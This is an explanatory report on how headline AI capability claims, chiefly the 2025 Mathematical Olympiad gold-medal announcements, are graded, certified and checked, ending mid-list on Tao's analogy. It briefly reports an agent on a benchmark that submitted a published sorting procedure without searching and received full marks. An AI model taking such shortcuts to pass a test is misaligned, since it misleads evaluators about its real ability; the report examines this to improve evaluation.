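# Who certifies headline AI capability milestones, and how self-reported results are checked

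## What a milestone claim says and what checking it involves

A milestone claim is a public statement that an artificial intelligence (AI) system has reached a named level of ability for the first time. Companies that build AI systems regularly make such claims, announcing a gold-medal score in a contest, a record on a hard test, or a solution to an open mathematical problem. Test results have affected funding and careers in the field for decades. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes a 1987 speech-recognition test, run by a US defence agency, in which the leading AI methods could not beat plain statistics. The result helped bring on a 25-year slump in funding and interest. A neural network's win on an image-classification test ended the slump in 2012.

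The company that built the system often also runs the test or chooses the graders, which makes the result self-reported. Certification is a statement by a named outside body that a specified part of a claim is true. It does not cover the rest of the claim.

In July 2025 Alexander Wei, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that an experimental model had scored 35 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the annual contest for the world's best secondary-school mathematicians. Contestants face six problems over two days, each worth seven points, and must write out full proofs. Wei's posts, which the discussion thread *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* reproduces, give further details: two sessions of 4.5 hours, no tools or internet, and three former medallists who graded each proof until they agreed. Boiled down, the claim is "our model scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 Olympiad",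 and five things have to hold for it to be worth what readers take it to be worth:

1. The questions were new to the system.
2. The system that the company named produced the answers.
3. The test conditions matched the company's description.
4. The grading was sound.
5. The company disclosed its unsuccessful attempts.

### From the questions to the grade

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) distinguish two forms. The milder is task contamination, where the model has trained on a benchmark's practice examples, so a problem meant to require reasoning becomes a familiar exercise. The worse is test-data contamination, where the model has trained on the test items themselves, or near-copies, and may only need to remember the answers.

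Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, tested for contamination in the AIME, an American math contest with numerical answers. They compared each model's scores on the 2024 and 2025 exams, using human contestants' results to adjust for differences in difficulty. Many models did better on the 2024 exam than expected from the human results, often by 10% to 20%, and one did better by about 40%. New exams can also be contaminated, as problems closely resembling 8 of the 30 from 2025 were already online before the contest.

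The Olympiad is unusually well protected against contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data. Its selectors reject candidate problems that resemble known ones (Huang and Yang, 2025, *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*), and a model finished before the contest cannot have trained on the problems chosen. Few tests have that advantage, and most developers neither track nor disclose contamination, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The usual substitute is a set of held-out questions, which the company being tested has never had access to.

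Checking a claim involves identifying the system tested, because it may differ from the one customers can buy. OpenAI's entry was an "experimental research model" with no product name, and Wei said the company would release nothing with that level of mathematical ability for several months. In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), Wei's colleague Sheryl Hsu confirmed that the new capabilities were not in GPT-5, the model OpenAI was about to sell. When Balunovic and colleagues ran GPT-5 on the same six problems, under different conditions, it averaged 16 points. A company can also test one variant of a model and release another, as Meta did with Llama 4 in 2025.

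Test conditions are everything besides the questions that affects a score, including time, computing power, tools, prompts, number of attempts and human help. Many of these depend on the test setup, the software that gives a model prompts, tools, memory and retries (engineers call it a "harness" or "scaffold"). Huang and Yang built a setup in which a model drafts a proof, revises it, lists its errors, repairs them and repeats the process. The setup accepts a proof only when it passes five checks out of five. They report that it solved five of the six Olympiad problems with each of three commercial models. The same models had earned 38.1% (GPT-5), 31.6% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 21.4% (Grok 4) of the marks in MathArena's tests, which used a simpler setup.

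Huang and Yang give their own result as about 85.7%, although five sixths is 83.3%. MathArena's paper reports that Grok 4 scored 5 points out of 42, or 12%, well below the figure that Huang and Yang quote for it. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) noted in August that nobody had independently verified the gold-level result with Gemini. But MathArena later ran the Gemini version itself on a 2025 contest for university students, and it scored 94.5% against 57.7% for the model alone, so the setup does have a large effect.

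Computing power also matters. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, treats a score as a function of how much the tester spends on each task. Testers commonly report the score at the point where more spending stops improving it. If the score keeps rising with spending, it has no definite value unless the tester states a budget. Even very slight human help can count. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* mentions people who gave Gemini 2.5 Pro an Olympiad problem followed by the words "Let's proceed by induction", which is help because choosing the method is a good part of solving such a problem.

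To grade a proof, an official IMO grader, or coordinator, applies a confidential marking scheme and agrees each mark with the contestant's team leader. OpenAI's three former medallists had no access to that process. MathArena's graders wrote their own scheme, and two of them marked each proof without knowing which model had produced it. Grading is difficult because a language model's wrong proof can read very well. According to OpenAI, the mathematician Terence Tao worries about arguments that look polished but hide the weak step.

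### Many tries, one answer

Best-of-n selection means producing n answers and submitting only the one that looks best. Take a system that solves a given problem on 20% of its tries. Each try fails with probability 0.8, so the chance that at least one of 32 independent tries succeeds is

$$1 - 0.8^{32} \approx 0.999$$

or 99.9%. Researchers call this figure coverage, or Pass@K for K tries. It becomes the system's score only if the system can pick out the right answer. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) defines the shortfall as Pass@K minus the rate at which the system actually hands in a correct answer.

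The shortfall can be big even with a decent checker. Suppose the checker passes every right answer and one in ten wrong answers. If 20 out of 100 answers are right, all 20 pass, along with 8 of the 80 wrong ones. A passing answer is therefore right 20 times out of 28, or 71%, and drawing more answers doesn't change that rate. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) states the general rule that, as one draws more samples, success levels off at the checker's precision, which is the share of passing answers that are right. Sound checkers are rare. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) lists code with a test suite, a proof in a proof-checking program and a number with an answer key as cases that have one, but adds that a wrong program can still pass a finite set of tests.

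A system that averages 20% over a whole test may solve the same fifth of the problems every time and never solve the rest, in which case giving it 32 tries at each problem would not raise its score.

In MathArena's Olympiad runs, the model wrote 32 proofs for each answer, then judged them against each other in a knockout tournament to select the one to submit. GPT-5 attempted six problems four times each, so it wrote 768 drafts for 24 submitted answers, at a cost of about $200. One of the human judges looked through some of the raw drafts and estimated that without selection the models would have scored below 10%.

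In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, compares submitting the best of several AI attempts to several students working separately and then handing in the best solution among them. This makes a direct comparison with one student unfair, but the score isn't fake, since a user could run the system the same way. Selection is part of the system's ability if the system picks an answer before anyone has graded the attempts. If people pick after seeing the grades, they are reporting coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct attempt) and calling it accuracy.

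Cline, a company that makes a coding agent, published *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* about the 2026 Olympiad. Cline ran each model several times and kept the best score on each problem. DeepSeek V4 Flash reached 30 points that way, one above the gold cutoff. The 12 cents is the cost of only the single best run, and AI models graded the answers. Cline discloses these details in the text but not in the headline.

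### Failures that nobody reports

The same arithmetic applies across teams. Say ten teams attempt a problem, each with a 10% chance of success, and those that fail stay silent. The chance that the public hears of at least one success is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

or 65%. Now compare methods that work 90% of the time. With those, the public would be all but certain to hear of a success, so the news is only about one and a half times as likely as it was with the weak methods. A single attempt that a team announced in advance would separate the two far better: success is nine times as likely with the strong method as with the weak one. One company that quietly tries ten models, or ten problems, creates the same distortion on its own.

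Tao (2026) described this bias in January, writing about the open problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. Two researchers, Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven, had begun to record failed attempts as well as successful ones, and the true success rate of AI tools came out at one or two per cent. With more than 600 problems open, even that rate yields about six to twelve solutions, each of them news. Systems have improved a great deal since then, so the rate is out of date, but the incentive to keep quiet about failures hasn't changed.

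### Four meanings of "verified"

Press reports use one word for several different findings. The narrowest is that the output is correct, for example, that a proof proves its theorem. Competent readers can confirm this from the text, without knowing anything about the system that produced it. Software can also confirm it. In the programming language Lean, a computer checks every step of a proof, so a person needs to understand only the statement of the theorem.

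A correct proof does not show how it was produced. Whether the company worked under the conditions it described is a second question, and the IMO declined to vouch for any company on it. Riehl reports that the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said the organisation "cannot validate the methods", including how much computing power the companies used and whether people had helped. He said the same about whether anyone could reproduce the results, which is a third question. Answering it requires a second run, ideally by someone else, because a company may have followed its stated conditions exactly and still have been lucky.

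Policy usually depends on the last meaning, that the result shows the ability readers infer from it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, accepted both companies' Olympiad golds (Google DeepMind had announced the same score) but concluded that they showed little new. The five solved problems ranged from 5 to 25 on a coach's difficulty scale, and an earlier Google system had already solved a problem rated 30. Neither company's system solved the sixth problem, which was rated 50. Epoch AI did see an advance in reliability, since each system had only one submission per problem and made no logical errors in its five proofs.

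*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test task that asked an agent to discover an efficient sorting procedure. The agent submitted the best-known published procedure, showed no sign of having searched for its own, and received full marks. The output was correct, but the score did not measure the ability to discover a procedure. Shao and colleagues argue that a score supports a claim of ability only if success on the test requires that ability. They audited 2,385 runs on 15 benchmarks, using an AI judge whose citations they checked against the run records. Where they could compare scores with and without a shortcut, the shortcut had added between 0.45 and 1.00 on tasks with a maximum score of 1.

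### Why the announcement comes before the check

An outside check takes time, and rivals may be days away from the same result. Whoever announces second gets less attention and presumably benefits less with investors and the researchers every laboratory wants to hire. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes benchmarks as an important lever for marketing. A company with an unreleased model has another reason not to wait. Until the product ships, a score is the main thing it has to show for the work, and a check that waited for the release would arrive months late.

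Outsiders often cannot repeat the test afterwards. They may lack the model, the budget or the settings, and held-out questions make repetition harder still, because keeping them secret to prevent contamination also keeps them from other testers. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) examined 49,865 pairings of a model with a benchmark and found that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of them. For 180 pairings with results from both the developer and an outsider, developers had reported an average of 0.0% of the basic details needed to repeat the test, and outsiders 16.6%. *Beyond Training* (2026) looked at the evaluation services of three vendors, including Amazon and Google, and found that none cryptographically signs its results, so readers have to trust whoever wrote the report.

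Researchers have not settled how much self-reporting inflates scores. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites research in which outside testers often got substantially lower scores than developers had reported, partly because developers used nonstandard prompts. By contrast, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated each model's ability twice, once from benchmarks that leading laboratories advertise and once from benchmarks that they don't, and the two estimates differed by little more than random splits of the data would produce. These findings are compatible, because the second study tests for a general bias across many results, which could be absent even if a few results were badly inflated. Milestone claims are exceptional results, so the second study offers only limited reassurance about them.

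### Who does the checking

Six kinds of certifier are now in use, and they see different parts of a claim.

- Contest organisers write new questions each year and sometimes grade AI entries alongside those of people.
- Test owners, who built a benchmark and hold its secret questions, run systems on it or confirm scores.
- Independent testers such as MathArena run models for themselves; some take payment, as Epoch AI did for *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities*, while keeping editorial control.
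- Proof-checking software such as Lean settles whether a proof is correct and is silent on who or what found it.
- Embedded evaluators are outside assessors with employee-like access inside an AI company, which can let them examine unreleased models and internal records.
- Government institutes test models on behalf of a state, with whatever access the law or an agreement with the company gives them.

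## The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad: who took part and when they announced

Each country sends up to six students to the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). In 2025, 630 students from 110 countries competed on Australia's Sunshine Coast, according to the Mathematical Association of America's *USA Earns Second Place at 66th International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025). The jury of team leaders sets the medal boundaries after the marking, so they vary from year to year. The British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2025 results* (2025) lists the boundaries as 35 points for gold, 28 for silver and 19 for bronze. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced a score of 35, the minimum for gold, which a student would get by solving five problems perfectly and scoring nothing on the sixth.

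Four companies' announcements came out over nine days:

- 15 and 16 July: students sat the two exams.
- 17 and 18 July: coordinators and team leaders agreed the marks. The programme in imof.co's *2025 International Mathematical Olympiad Alumni Reunion* puts the final jury meeting on the night of the 18th.
- 19 July: students received their medals at the closing ceremony. OpenAI posted its result at about 6 pm local time, which was 1 am in California.
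- 21 July: Google DeepMind announced 35 points.
- 23 July: ByteDance announced 30 points, a silver-medal score.
- 28 July: Harmonic announced a gold-medal-level result.

### Official and unofficial entries

The IMO had invited AI companies to Australia for the first time. Members of the Lean community's public chat forum copied part of the IMO's closing-day statement into Jiang's (2025) thread *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025*. In that passage, the IMO described a "fringe event" where company representatives presented their work to students, and said these companies had "privately tested closed-source AI models on this year's problems". The passage contains no company names, scores or mention of grading.

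Google DeepMind had the strongest claim to official recognition. In *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, Luong and Lockhart (2025) wrote that the company was part of an "inaugural cohort" whose answers IMO coordinators had graded and certified by the same criteria as students' answers. Their announcement quotes the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirming the company's score of 35 points.

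ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, also took part "by official invitation", according to its research team, ByteDance Seed (2025). Its system, Seed Prover, writes proofs in Lean and worked for three days, far longer than students have. The team confirmed its score of 30 with the IMO before publishing. Seed Prover earned that score by solving four problems and gaining two points on another. It completed the remaining proof after four more days of searching, but ByteDance did not count that in the score.

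Harmonic, a start-up that builds mathematical AI, argued that its proofs needed no human checking because the software Lean had verified them. *Aristotle Achieves Gold Medal-Level Performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025), the company's announcement, does not claim that the IMO marked any of its work. Harmonic used the same announcement to launch an iPhone app.

OpenAI ran its model on the problems itself. Wei said in Sequoia Capital's interview with the team, *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, that the company had hired outside medallists to grade the proofs. Joseph Myers, a coordinator at the 2025 Olympiad, wrote that he didn't think any of the 91 coordinators in Australia had assessed the proofs. According to Mashable (2025), OpenAI held that it had not formally cooperated with the IMO and so was not bound by any agreement.

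Even for the invited companies, "official" is a loose word. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* reported that no formal agreements, regulations or parameters governed AI participation. Harmonic's chief executive wrote in Meiburg's (2025) thread *Harmonic* that there had been "no official AI competition". Myers agreed, saying that people at the IMO had emphasised the point. At most, an "official" result meant that the IMO had invited the company and some coordinators had read its answers.

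There were no published rules, so no company had to declare beforehand that it would take part. In late June, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who promotes computer-checked proof, had warned on the forum of "possible chaos", partly because nobody knew who would enter or who would keep quiet after a poor result. In the same thread another mathematician, Patrick Massot, said he had heard from Google DeepMind's team that it was not interested in competing, since a gold would surprise nobody and anything less would look like failure. He added that this could be a bluff. Students cannot keep a poor result quiet, because the IMO publishes their marks even when they score zero. The IMO's statement did not name the companies that had tested models, so readers could not tell from it whether any of them had done badly and said nothing.

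### The invitation that OpenAI says it declined

OpenAI and the IMO were in contact before the contest, although accounts of what the IMO offered differ. Noam Brown, a researcher on OpenAI's team, wrote after Google's announcement that the IMO had emailed about two months earlier about "participating in a formal (Lean) version of the IMO". OpenAI declined because it was working on reasoning in ordinary language, and Brown added that nobody had approached the company about an ordinary-language option. The programmer Simon Willison's weblog entry *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* reproduces Brown's posts.

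A forum member in Thaman's (2025) thread *gdm claims gold medal* quoted Brown describing the email differently, as an offer from the IMO to provide Lean versions of the problems immediately after the competition. This wording suggests an offer to send files, while his first suggests an invitation to enter something. In Sequoia Capital's interview, the host called Lean "the official kind of IMO AI track" and asked whether that was why OpenAI had avoided it. Brown answered "Yeah, that's right" and gave the company's preference for general methods as the reason.

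Myers's recollection fits the second wording better. He believed the IMO had been ready to supply Lean versions to any company that wanted them. At the start of the event, the chief coordinator had asked him about preparing some. A few days later it emerged that all the companies wanted the problems in English, so by then there was no Lean track, and there may never have been one.

OpenAI could probably have had its English proofs graded if it had asked, as Google did. Forum member Junyan Xu made this point at the time and found it unclear why OpenAI hadn't cooperated. Timing may be part of the reason, because Wei said the final push for the Olympiad lasted only a couple of months, and the email would have arrived at about the time that push began. Brown recalled that a colleague would gladly have bet against a gold at two-to-one odds around then. A team with those prospects has little reason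 to commit to a public result, but this is a guess, and nobody at OpenAI has given it as the reason.

### Who had agreed to wait, and until when

The dispute over OpenAI's timing turns on what the IMO asked for and of whom. Five people have given accounts.

| Who | Their account of the delay | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Joseph Myers, coordinator | Coordinators generally felt that companies should wait at least a week after the closing ceremony | His own contacts at the event; the IMO's secretary general was happy for him to report the general feeling against early announcements |
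| Mikhail Samin, a critic of OpenAI posting on X | Companies that cooperated met IMO staff on 16 July and agreed to wait until 28 July or later | People he did not name; Harmonic's schedule fits |
| Gregor Dolinar, IMO president | The invited companies agreed; OpenAI did not respond | His word, as head of the organisation |
| Noam Brown, OpenAI | A board member asked OpenAI to wait until after the ceremony, and nobody asked for longer | His word; he did not name the board member |
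| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | The board asked all AI laboratories to wait until experts had verified the results and students had received their acclaim; it then gave Google permission to publish | His word; Dolinar's quotation in Google's announcement fits |

Most of these accounts could be true at once. The invited companies could have agreed on 28 July at a meeting that OpenAI did not attend, while a board member who heard from Brown on the day asked only for what seemed achievable. Hassabis's account gives no date, so permission to publish on 21 July need not have broken any agreement. A week after the ceremony was 26 July, and 28 July was the following Monday, so the coordinators' view and the companies' date could have a common origin.

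Two contradictions remain. In a post reproduced in the thread *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, Samin wrote that the organisers had directly asked OpenAI not to announce immediately after the Olympiad. Brown wrote that nobody had asked it to wait past the end of the ceremony. Samin credited part of the post to a friend, and Brown's only witness is an unnamed board member, so an outsider has no good way to tell who is right. Dolinar and Brown also disagree. Dolinar says that OpenAI did not respond, while Brown says that it replied to the spring email and declined, though they may mean different messages.

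Brown's wording also shifted. The news story *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* (2025) quotes an early post in which he wrote that OpenAI wasn't in touch with the IMO and that he had told "one organizer" about the coming post. He later described the organiser as a board member and mentioned the spring email. These statements don't strictly contradict each other, but "we weren't in touch" is a poor description of a company that had turned down an offer two months before.

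Samin was wrong to write that OpenAI posted "BEFORE the closing ceremony", a claim the news story repeated as a contradiction of Brown. A volunteer grader at the event, writing in *IMO 2025* (2025), put the post within one hour of the students receiving their medals at the ceremony. Myers, who was also there, wrote that it came before the closing *party*. Both accounts fit the time Brown gave. Samin's version probably began as a misreading of Myers.

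OpenAI appears to have kept the one promise it admits making. The stronger complaint is that it could easily have found out what everyone else had agreed to. Google DeepMind's team had also faced the question of when to announce in 2024. Oliver Nash, who worked on that year's entry, recalled in Jiang's (2025) thread *openai claiming gold medal results* that the team had committed to sharing nothing until the competition was over, because "this is a kids event".

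### Where "rude and inappropriate" comes from

The best-known criticism of OpenAI's timing, that it was "rude and inappropriate", comes from Myers, who posted it on the Lean forum on 19 July, a few hours after OpenAI's announcement. Some outlets have wrongly attributed the phrase to Terence Tao.

Myers had spoken to the IMO's secretary general, Ria van Huffel, at the closing party. He wrote that he could not speak for the IMO or its board and had not managed to talk to Dolinar. Van Huffel was happy for him to report a "general sense" among the jury and the coordinators that it was rude and inappropriate for AI developers to announce results too close to the Olympiad, when attention belonged to the contestants. The criticism applies to any developer that announces early, though OpenAI was the one under discussion.

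Samin then posted the remark on X with a screenshot, presenting it as a judgement on OpenAI from an unnamed coordinator on the sixth problem. Mashable treated the whole matter as hearsay because Myers had not publicly confirmed that the screenshot was genuine. That was reasonable then, but the forum's archive contains the original under Myers's name, so the wording is documented. The claim that the jury and coordinators generally felt this way still rests on Myers's summary, given with van Huffel's consent, and was never a formal finding by the IMO.

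Tao's comment was about method, not the timing of announcements. He wrote that he would not comment on any self-reported competition result "for which the methodology was not disclosed in advance", and added that he had no single result in mind. The mix-up may have started with readers who treated the two complaints as one. In *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, a commenter introduced Samin's post as a possible explanation for Tao's reaction.

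### What the early announcement changed

*OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* reports that Google DeepMind had prepared its results for the agreed date and moved its announcement forward to 21 July because of OpenAI's. Hassabis said Google could now announce because the board's conditions had been met. Both accounts may be right, since OpenAI's announcement could have led Google to ask for permission. Another explanation, that Google had been waiting for its own publicity department, circulated on X over the weekend. Willison published it as an unconfirmed rumour, then corrected it when Hassabis's post appeared.

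ByteDance followed two days later. Only Harmonic waited until the agreed date, 28 July, and Myers thanked it for doing so. Three companies had already published by then, so Harmonic's announcement benefited least from novelty.

The Lean forum went through the same sequence on a smaller scale. Early on 21 July, members Jason Rute and Justin Asher proposed in Asher's (2025) thread *OpenAI IMO Gold Medal* that, out of respect for the students, everyone stop discussing OpenAI's model until the other companies had announced. Google's announcement appeared less than seventeen hours later. Twelve minutes after the first message about it, someone asked whether it was safe to declare the embargo over.

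The complaint on the students' behalf is that they lost attention they had earned. *IMO 2025*, written by a grader, says they deserved "the sole limelight for much longer than one hour" and that news coverage would otherwise have gone to their achievements. Buzzard called the early post "quite distasteful". The International Olympiad in Informatics' *IC 2025 Jul minutes* (2025) record a committee member citing the "immense backlash" at the IMO as a cautionary tale while the committee discussed its own plans for AI companies.

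Dolinar, however, thought the publicity had helped. He has a point, because nobody knows how much coverage the students would have had in a year without AI, and a school mathematics contest rarely makes international news. Free Malaysia Today's *Humans beat AI gold-level score at top maths contest* (2025) put the students first in its headline. But the volunteers who complained were concerned about attention for the winners, which is not quite the same as publicity for the Olympiad.

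The harm to checking is harder to offset. Myers correctly predicted in June that companies in a hurry would announce while many of the people best placed to comment were busy at the Olympiad or travelling home from Australia. Employees of another company also approached the graders with laptops during the celebrations and asked for marks on the spot. OpenAI did post its proofs publicly on the day, so any mathematician with time to spare could start reading them. Still, the public would have lost nothing if OpenAI had waited nine days, until 28 July, because the model was not about to go on sale and the delay would not have affected whether the proofs were correct.

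### How the press reported the two results

By 22 July there were two claims of 35 points, one graded by IMO coordinators and the other by graders the company had hired. Many readers would not have learned the difference from the news. heise online ran the headline *OpenAI and Google win gold at the Math Olympics*, although neither company had been a contestant. Free Malaysia Today also covered the two results together, but it reported who had graded OpenAI's proofs and included the IMO's caveat.

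Scientific American, by contrast, called both golds "unofficial". This is accurate in that no AI system could win a medal, but it obscures that the IMO had confirmed only one of the two scores. Willison was more careful to separate the strength of a result from the strength of the evidence for it. He called Google's result "equally impressive", then noted that, as far as he could tell, Google had taken part officially and OpenAI had not.

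The medal itself contributed to the confusion, because "gold" in 2025 covered everyone from perfect scorers down to the forty-five students tied at the boundary of 35 points. A coordinator who blogs as vEnhance (2025) wrote in *IMO 2024 and 2025* that he found comparisons between human and computer medals "more distracting than helpful". He thought they mattered mainly to a public that cannot follow the problems, and that interested readers would do better to look at the problems and solutions.

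Companies' own language also loosened over time. In July, Luong and Lockhart wrote of "gold-medal level performance" and ended with a note that the IMO's review covered only the answers. By 17 September, Google had a programming contest result to announce as well. Breuer (2025), in *Gemini achieved gold-medal performance at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, called the July result "our gold-medal win at the International Mathematical Olympiad", and Lin and Cheng (2025), in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, also called it a "gold-medal win".

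## The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad: who graded the answers and what the grades show

With scores of 35, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would each have dropped from gold to silver if they had lost a single point. Their claims therefore depend on how strictly graders read their five proofs. The IMO has an elaborate procedure for grading proofs strictly, and the four companies' answers went through very different amounts of it.

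### How coordinators mark a student's script

Evan Chen, a coach of the US team who blogs as vEnhance, was a coordinator at the 2024 and 2025 Olympiads. The coordinators for each problem first solve it themselves. Then, before seeing any student's work, they write the marking scheme, which lists the typical kinds of progress and how many of the seven points each is worth. Chen counts writing the scheme in advance among the hardest parts of the job. His problem in 2024 was about a snail crossing a grid of hidden monsters, and the first draft of its scheme took most of a day. His team worked out what every correct strategy must look like, so it could foresee most of what students would write. The scheme had items labelled A to K, but for almost every script, only two of them mattered, each worth one point.

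The coordinators then read the scripts, which took Chen from about three in the afternoon until about one in the morning, with the meetings due to begin a few hours later. Students write in their own languages, and their team leader translates where necessary. The leader, who has read the same scripts, makes the best honest case for each student, while the coordinators try to hold every country to the same standard. People at the IMO jokingly compare leaders to defence attorneys and coordinators to prosecutors, though Chen found the meetings much friendlier than that. If the two sides cannot agree, the dispute can go to the final jury meeting, but none came close to that in 2024.

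Joseph Myers, the coordinator who criticised the early announcements, described in Jiang's forum thread how leaders and coordinators bargain over marks. He said leaders are good at asking for points for anything that vaguely resembles an item in the marking scheme, and that coordinators are good at refusing such requests. Coordinators also tell leaders about marks they have missed, he said.

In 2025 Chen marked problem 3, with about a hundred scripts at his table. The marking scheme was harsh, and several times he had to call over the problem captain, the coordinator in charge, to assure a team leader that it really was that strict. The scheme did not cover some mistakes, such as a construction that was correct except at a single value. The same ruling has to apply to every student who made such a mistake, so coordinators consult one another and the captain before they settle a mark.

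Much of this procedure doesn't affect the score of a complete proof, which gets 7 under any marking scheme. A good mathematician can recognise such a proof without seeing the scheme. On Chen's 2024 problem, most scripts were worth 0, 1 or 7. The procedure matters for nearly complete proofs, where a strict grader takes off a point and a generous one doesn't. A company claiming exactly 35 would drop from gold to silver if it lost that point.

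Myers had set out in June how he thought coordinators should mark AI answers written in ordinary language. He said the people who had marked students' work on a problem should also mark the AI answers to it. A system that made several attempts should select its submission without human help, and the answer should be no longer than a human could have written. He added that any company wanting its answers marked this way should already have been talking to the organisers.

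### Where each company's grade came from

OpenAI's grading was furthest from that procedure. Its three former medallists marked each proof independently before agreeing on a score, according to Alexander Wei's posts, which Willison quotes. Wei did not name the graders or give their marking scheme. Requiring unanimity is a good defence against one careless grader but a weaker one against shared leniency, because OpenAI had hired all three and nobody had the job of arguing for a lower mark.

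The style of the proofs added to this worry. They are terse and ungrammatical, with fragments such as "So cannot. So indeed" between the steps. One member of the Lean forum found them unreadable and concluded that the score depended on how charitable the grader was. Andy Jiang, who had started the thread, skimmed some of them and thought the mathematics quite clear, but said he had not checked it. Epoch AI examined the proofs more closely, called the phrasing "telegraphic" and the logic "perfectly human-like", and found no logical gap in any of the five. Its assessment is better evidence for OpenAI's score than the graders' agreement because readers can compare it with the published proofs, but it isn't a mark under the IMO's scheme.

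Luong and Lockhart of Google DeepMind wrote that IMO coordinators had "officially graded and certified" the company's answers using the same criteria as for students. Demis Hassabis, the company's head, said "IMO coordinators and experts" did the grading, which is a slightly broader description.

Some of the coordinators who marked the students' work objected to this sort of language. *IMO 2025*, by one of them, calls it a misrepresentation "at best" to claim that an AI model's solutions were "officially graded", because a company that consults a couple of individual coordinators has not gone through channels endorsed by the officials who ran the marking. Another advised scepticism about any claim that coordinators had verified a result. Both had seen company employees with laptops at the closing celebrations, asking for marks on the spot. Marking done this way involves no team leader, no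 comparison with other scripts and no discussion among the coordinators.

Neither of them named the company with the laptops. The grader said only that it was not the one that had just announced its result, so the episode is not evidence against Google DeepMind in particular. Google DeepMind's best answer to the general charge is the statement in its announcement from the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, whose confirmation of the score is official, unlike a chat over dinner. He also reported what "IMO graders" had thought of the solutions, and the company thanked him for his "support and endorsement".

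That settles whether the IMO endorsed the score, but Luong and Lockhart do not say how many coordinators read the proofs, whether they had also marked the same problems for students, or whether anyone argued over the marks as a team leader would. "The same criteria" could mean the full grading procedure or one person applying the marking scheme. Five complete, readable proofs would probably get the same score either way, so the dispute is mainly about what readers took "officially" to mean.

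ByteDance's score of 30 was the lowest of the four, and it is unusually well documented. ByteDance Seed published the marks for each problem (2, 7, 7, 7, 7 and 0) and thanked the IMO for helping to organise the scoring. *Seed-Prover* (Chen et al., 2025) adds that the IMO committee required all submissions by 18 July. By then the system had found the right construction for problem 1 but had no proof, and it received two points. Lean could not have awarded those points, because it either accepts a complete proof or rejects it, so somebody had to judge what the unfinished answer was worth, presumably using the marking scheme.

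ByteDance missed a gold-medal score because its system needed four more days after the deadline to finish problem 1. The company's announcement separated the results from before and after the deadline, as does the results table in *Seed-Prover*, which lists four problems solved and a fifth "post-competition". The paper's abstract combines them, stating that the team took part in the Olympiad and fully proved five of the six problems. A few months later, Harmonic's technical paper credited ByteDance with "a gold-medal IMO 2025 score", which the IMO had never given it.

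Harmonic checked its proofs with Lean instead of human graders. The Harmonic Team's *Aristotle* (2025) counts a problem as solved only if the system produced a complete machine-verified proof. The system solved five problems, which at seven points each gives a score of 35. This is a fair inference about the proofs, since any grader would give a complete proof full marks.

A person still has to check that the theorem in Lean is the one the IMO asked for. Harmonic's staff translated each problem by hand, and ByteDance also used human experts. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard pointed out in Jiang's thread that a team could write several versions of a problem and keep the one on which its machine made progress. He had emailed the organisers to suggest an official translation but had received no reply. Harmonic published its Lean statements with its proofs, so anyone who reads Lean can compare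 the statements with the original problems. Readers can't tell from the files how many versions Harmonic tried, but there is no sign that it tried more than one.

### Dolinar's two statements

In the IMO's closing-day statement of 19 July, Dolinar said that the organisation could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing power they had used, whether humans had been involved and whether anyone could reproduce the results. He added, in a less well-known sentence, that "correct mathematical proofs, whether produced by the brightest students or AI models ...". On 21 July, in Google DeepMind's announcement, he confirmed that the company had earned 35 points, "a gold medal score", and said that graders had found its solutions clear and precise. AFP's *Humans outperform AI at top maths contest despite gold level scores* reported the praise and the caution together, which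 can make him seem to be hedging.

IMO coordinators mark only the written proofs. They can tell whether each of the five proofs is complete, regardless of whether the author took four hours or four weeks. But the proofs don't show whether a system threw away earlier drafts or a mathematician suggested a method halfway through. The IMO knows how students worked because invigilators watch the exam. The companies ran their models privately, so the IMO had only the finished text.

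Luong and Lockhart's headline was that an advanced version of Gemini "officially achieves gold-medal standard". In a note at the end of the announcement, they wrote that the IMO had confirmed the answers were complete and correct, but acknowledged that its review "does not extend to validating our system, processes, or underlying model". The claim that Gemini wrote the answers unaided and within 4.5 hours therefore rests on Google DeepMind's own statement.

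Google DeepMind and OpenAI are therefore in the same position on those points. Official grading gave Google DeepMind's result an advantage only on whether the proofs deserved full marks. Outsiders could most easily have checked that themselves, because both companies published their proofs.

### How a change of format changes the score

Terence Tao, himself a former IMO gold medallist, explained in a post on Mastodon why the missing information matters. He asked readers to imagine a human team of six whose leader is allowed to change the rules. The leader might:

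- give the students several days for each question;
- rewrite the questions in a form that the students find easier to work with;
- allow calculators, algebra software, proof assistants, textbooks or the internet;
- let all six work on the same problem and share their partial progress and dead ends;
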